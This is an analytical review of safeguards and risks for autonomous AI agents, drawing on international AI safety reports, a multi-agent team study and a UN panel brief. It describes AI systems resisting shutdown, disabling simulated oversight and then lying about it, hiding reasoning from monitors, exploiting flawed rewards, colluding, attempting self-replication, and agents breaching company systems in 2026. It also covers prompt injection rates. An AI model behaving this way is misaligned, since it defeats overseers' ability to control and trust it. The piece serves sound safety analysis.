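When an agent is misused, the person directing it wants the harm to happen and will not intervene. Agents can replace the people whose help the plan would otherwise need and who might prevent it. A fraud that requires ten employees can fail if one of them refuses or reports it, but fewer people are in a position to stop it if one person can run it with agents.

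### Human approval and automatic monitoring

One possible safeguard is to have people approve the important steps and leave the rest to software. The Second Key Update, which the UK government published in November 2025, reports that some developers already require users to confirm an agent's plans before it acts.

Approval works best when the important steps are few and easy to recognise. A user can let an agent compare 20 hotels unsupervised, then check the hotel, dates and price before it pays. But a coding agent's plan to "remove unused files" sounds harmless, and the user may not learn which files the agent meant until they are gone. Agents also change their plans when something unexpected happens, so an agent may not do what the user approved.

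Software can monitor an agent as fast as the agent works. The update says developers can monitor the computing hardware, the requests a system receives, the model's internal computations, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before an answer) and its outputs. The 2026 Report adds an agent's exchanges with outside tools and with other agents.

Such monitoring can prevent many harms, but it has known weaknesses. If developers train a model with feedback on its chain of thought, the model may learn to omit suspicious steps from its reasoning while still producing the unwanted result. The monitor then flags fewer problems even though the model's behaviour has not improved.

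Attackers can also make repeated attempts at prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, so that it acts against the user's wishes. The Second Key Update reports that success rates had been falling, but attackers given ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, a defence that blocked 93% of single attempts would produce that result. A safeguard can therefore do well in a test of single attempts and still be inadequate for an agent that reads thousands of web pages.

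Developers respond by combining safeguards, a strategy called defence-in-depth. Three checks that each miss 20% of harmful actions would together miss only 0.8% if their misses were unrelated, but still 20% if they all missed the same actions. The rate for any real system lies somewhere in between, and an attacker who studies the checks can push it towards 20%.

Limiting an agent's permissions avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on detection. An agent that can spend at most £50 cannot lose more than £50, whatever goes wrong with its reasoning. The 2026 Report lists three features of an agent's surroundings that affect the risk of loss of control: its permissions, its access to resources such as the internet or cloud computing, and how critical the systems it works with are. But tight limits also make an agent less useful, and Bengio and colleagues note that companies may face pressure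 to loosen them when safeguards are costly or slow to develop.

Researchers have also suggested giving agents secure digital identities and logging their actions, so that after a failure investigators can establish which system caused the harm and who authorised it. According to the Second Key Update, it is too early to tell whether these measures will work at scale. They would help policymakers decide who is liable for harm caused by an agent, a problem the 2026 Report raises.

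Approval and monitoring allow people to oversee autonomous agents. This does not refute the argument linking autonomy to risk, because careful approval reduces some of the speed and savings that made the agent attractive, and automatic monitoring is an imperfect substitute for a careful person. The 2026 Report concludes that no combination of methods yet ensures the reliability that critical fields require.

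### Unreliability as a danger and as a limit

The reports treat agents' unreliability as a danger in some chapters and as a reassurance in others. The Interim Report says that it makes accidents more likely, but also reports broad agreement among experts that known AI systems were too limited in their capabilities to pose a significant risk of loss of control. The later editions follow the same pattern.

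| Edition | How agents' failures could cause harm | Why loss of control was not an immediate risk |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Report | Agents fail at complex tasks, with less oversight to prevent accidents | Known systems had limited capabilities |
| 2025 Report | Agents spread AI to more uses with less oversight | Existing systems could not undermine human control, although o1 had made modest advances in relevant abilities |
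| 2026 Report | Agents can do damage before anyone can step in | Agents could not work alone for long enough, and relevant behaviour in laboratories was usually crude or detected |

These positions are compatible because an agent needs far less capability to cause an accident than to cause a loss of control. An agent that can't finish a week-long project can still delete a database. The 2026 Report uses "loss of control" only for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. To cause that, a system would have to combine evading oversight, carrying out long plans and stopping people from intervening, and do so outside the laboratory.

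Whether progress makes agents safer depends on why they fail. Bengio and colleagues define reliability as how far a system functions as its developer or user intends. A system can fall short because it lacks skill, or because it skilfully pursues something nobody intended, which researchers call misalignment. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old location. Better navigation would not have fixed this, because the agent had learned to reach that location rather than the coin.

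Greater skill therefore prevents some accidents, but if misalignment persists, it also removes the main reason experts gave for not worrying about loss of control.

The evidence on whether misalignment will persist is mixed. Bengio noted in 2024 that better tools for training and oversight had made some of the more capable systems easier to control. By 2026, he and his colleagues also cited early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit flaws in their feedback by finding unwanted behaviour that developers mistakenly reward.

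The 2025 Report also discusses mathematical models in which sufficiently capable AI systems tend to resist control because they can achieve most goals more reliably if nobody can interfere. Even a system whose only goal was to fetch coffee would have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not fetch anything afterwards. However, some of the main models assume that a system is equally likely to learn any of the possible lessons from its training, whereas developers work hard to make some lessons much more likely than others. The models show how the problem could arise but do not estimate how likely it is.

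Laboratory studies offer more direct evidence, though much of it concerns what models can do. In one study cited in the 2026 Report, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. Because of that instruction, the study is weak evidence of how the models would behave in ordinary use, but it does show that they could recognise oversight as an obstacle and act against it.

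Some of the reassurance in the 2026 Report is now out of date. It rested partly on agents' failures at longer tasks, and leading agents can now complete much longer ones. The Report also noted that models could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves to new computers, such as passing identity checks. The results it charted for these steps came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both much weaker than the agents of late 2026. The expert judgement of early 2026 therefore needs new evidence to support it, although this does not show that current agents could cause loss of control.

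Neither the risk from unreliable agents nor the risk of loss of control is well measured. The 2026 Report describes systematic tests of agents' reliability as limited and unstandardised. It also notes a lack of detailed analysis of how loss of control would unfold, and it is unclear what level of capability should trigger mandatory safeguards. Without these measurements, nobody can say whether a more skilful agent lowers or raises the total risk.

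### Several agents working together

The 2026 Report gives reasons to doubt how well agents can check each other's work, which a company might have them do if it cannot afford human reviewers. If a lead agent divides a literature review among several others, a false claim from one of them can end up in the final text. Agents built on the same model may also make the same mistakes, so one may approve another's error. Agents with different goals can conflict, and some researchers worry that agents could collude. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that there was little evidence of such failures in deployed systems.

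In a later controlled study, *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan and colleagues compared single agents with teams of agents on software and consulting tasks and scored the safety of the results. In one analysis, single agents scored 24 percentage points higher than teams without special safety arrangements.

The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. For each run, they recorded whether any agent tested the pipeline it was working on, whether any discovered that the pipeline caused harm, and whether any tried to fix it. If diffusion of responsibility explained the gap, teams and single agents that behaved the same way in all three respects should have received similar scores. The researchers therefore estimated how much of the gap remained as they accounted for each behaviour.

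| Behaviour taken into account | Remaining advantage of single agents |
|---|---|
| None | 24.1 points |
| Testing | 18.4 points |
| Testing and discovering harm | 16.8 points |
| Testing, discovering harm and trying to fix it | 3.9 points |

Together, the three behaviours account for 84% of the gap. More than half of the gap disappears only when the researchers add attempts to fix the harm to the analysis. That is less informative than it looks, because an agent that tries to repair a harmful system will usually make it safer, whatever prompted the attempt. The figures show that the difference lies in what agents did about harm, but they do not prove why teams did less.

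The experiments with different team arrangements are better evidence of the cause. When the researchers named one agent as safety lead, teams tested and fixed problems much as single agents did. A written safety document raised scores modestly but did not restore this pattern. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made agents more cautious in decisions about individual parts of the work. A group chat restored the pattern in this analysis but did not reliably help across the study. Combining the safety lead with the document worked most reliably.

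The document also reminded the team about safety, but it did not have the same effect on testing and fixing as naming a lead. This supports the explanation that naming a lead works by making someone responsible, not simply by reminding the team. It also implies that a company does not add oversight just by adding more agents. A person or agent has to be responsible for finding and fixing problems.

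### The UN panel's brief

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and parts of those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief released in September by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, examines the incident. The brief draws on disclosures by both companies, an independent investigation by METR and wider research.

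Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, interpreted the incident using the 2026 Report's three conditions for loss of control. The AI system must have a goal that nobody intended, be able to pursue that goal, and work in surroundings that give it the opportunity. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), he said that all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The incident is an important addition to the evidence because the 2026 Report, published in February, had described signs of the relevant abilities mainly in laboratory settings. But the incident does not independently confirm the framework, since Bengio led both publications.

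The incident does not meet the 2026 Report's definition of loss of control, because people did stop the agents. The panel uses a less strict definition, a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It is less clear whether the incident meets this one, because stopping a system once does not show that people can do so reliably.

The panel also argues that stopping this activity does not guarantee that people will keep control of more capable agents, but it gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. That caution is justified, since one incident can show that something is possible but is little evidence of how often it will happen. The brief reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power, cybersecurity and other fields as options for decision-makers, but makes no recommendations.

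Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the panel treats the breach mainly as a failure to align a model, when it was a failure of corporate oversight. They fear that this framing makes a company's conduct look like a technical mystery and distracts from corporate liability, which already has a long record of use. They also question why the panel chose this incident for its first brief and criticise the panel's lack of transparency.

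The disagreement is partly about emphasis. The panel acknowledges that the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity was overlooked, but it is more concerned about how developers train agents. On the three-condition account, a safer environment alone would have prevented the breach, whatever goals the agents had. Tucker and colleagues are persuasive about what to do first, because companies can tighten permissions and security now, while nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an agent has the intended goals. Liability would give companies a strong reason to improve their security, but it wouldn't resolve the panel's longer-term question of whether safeguards will still work once agents can understand and plan around them.
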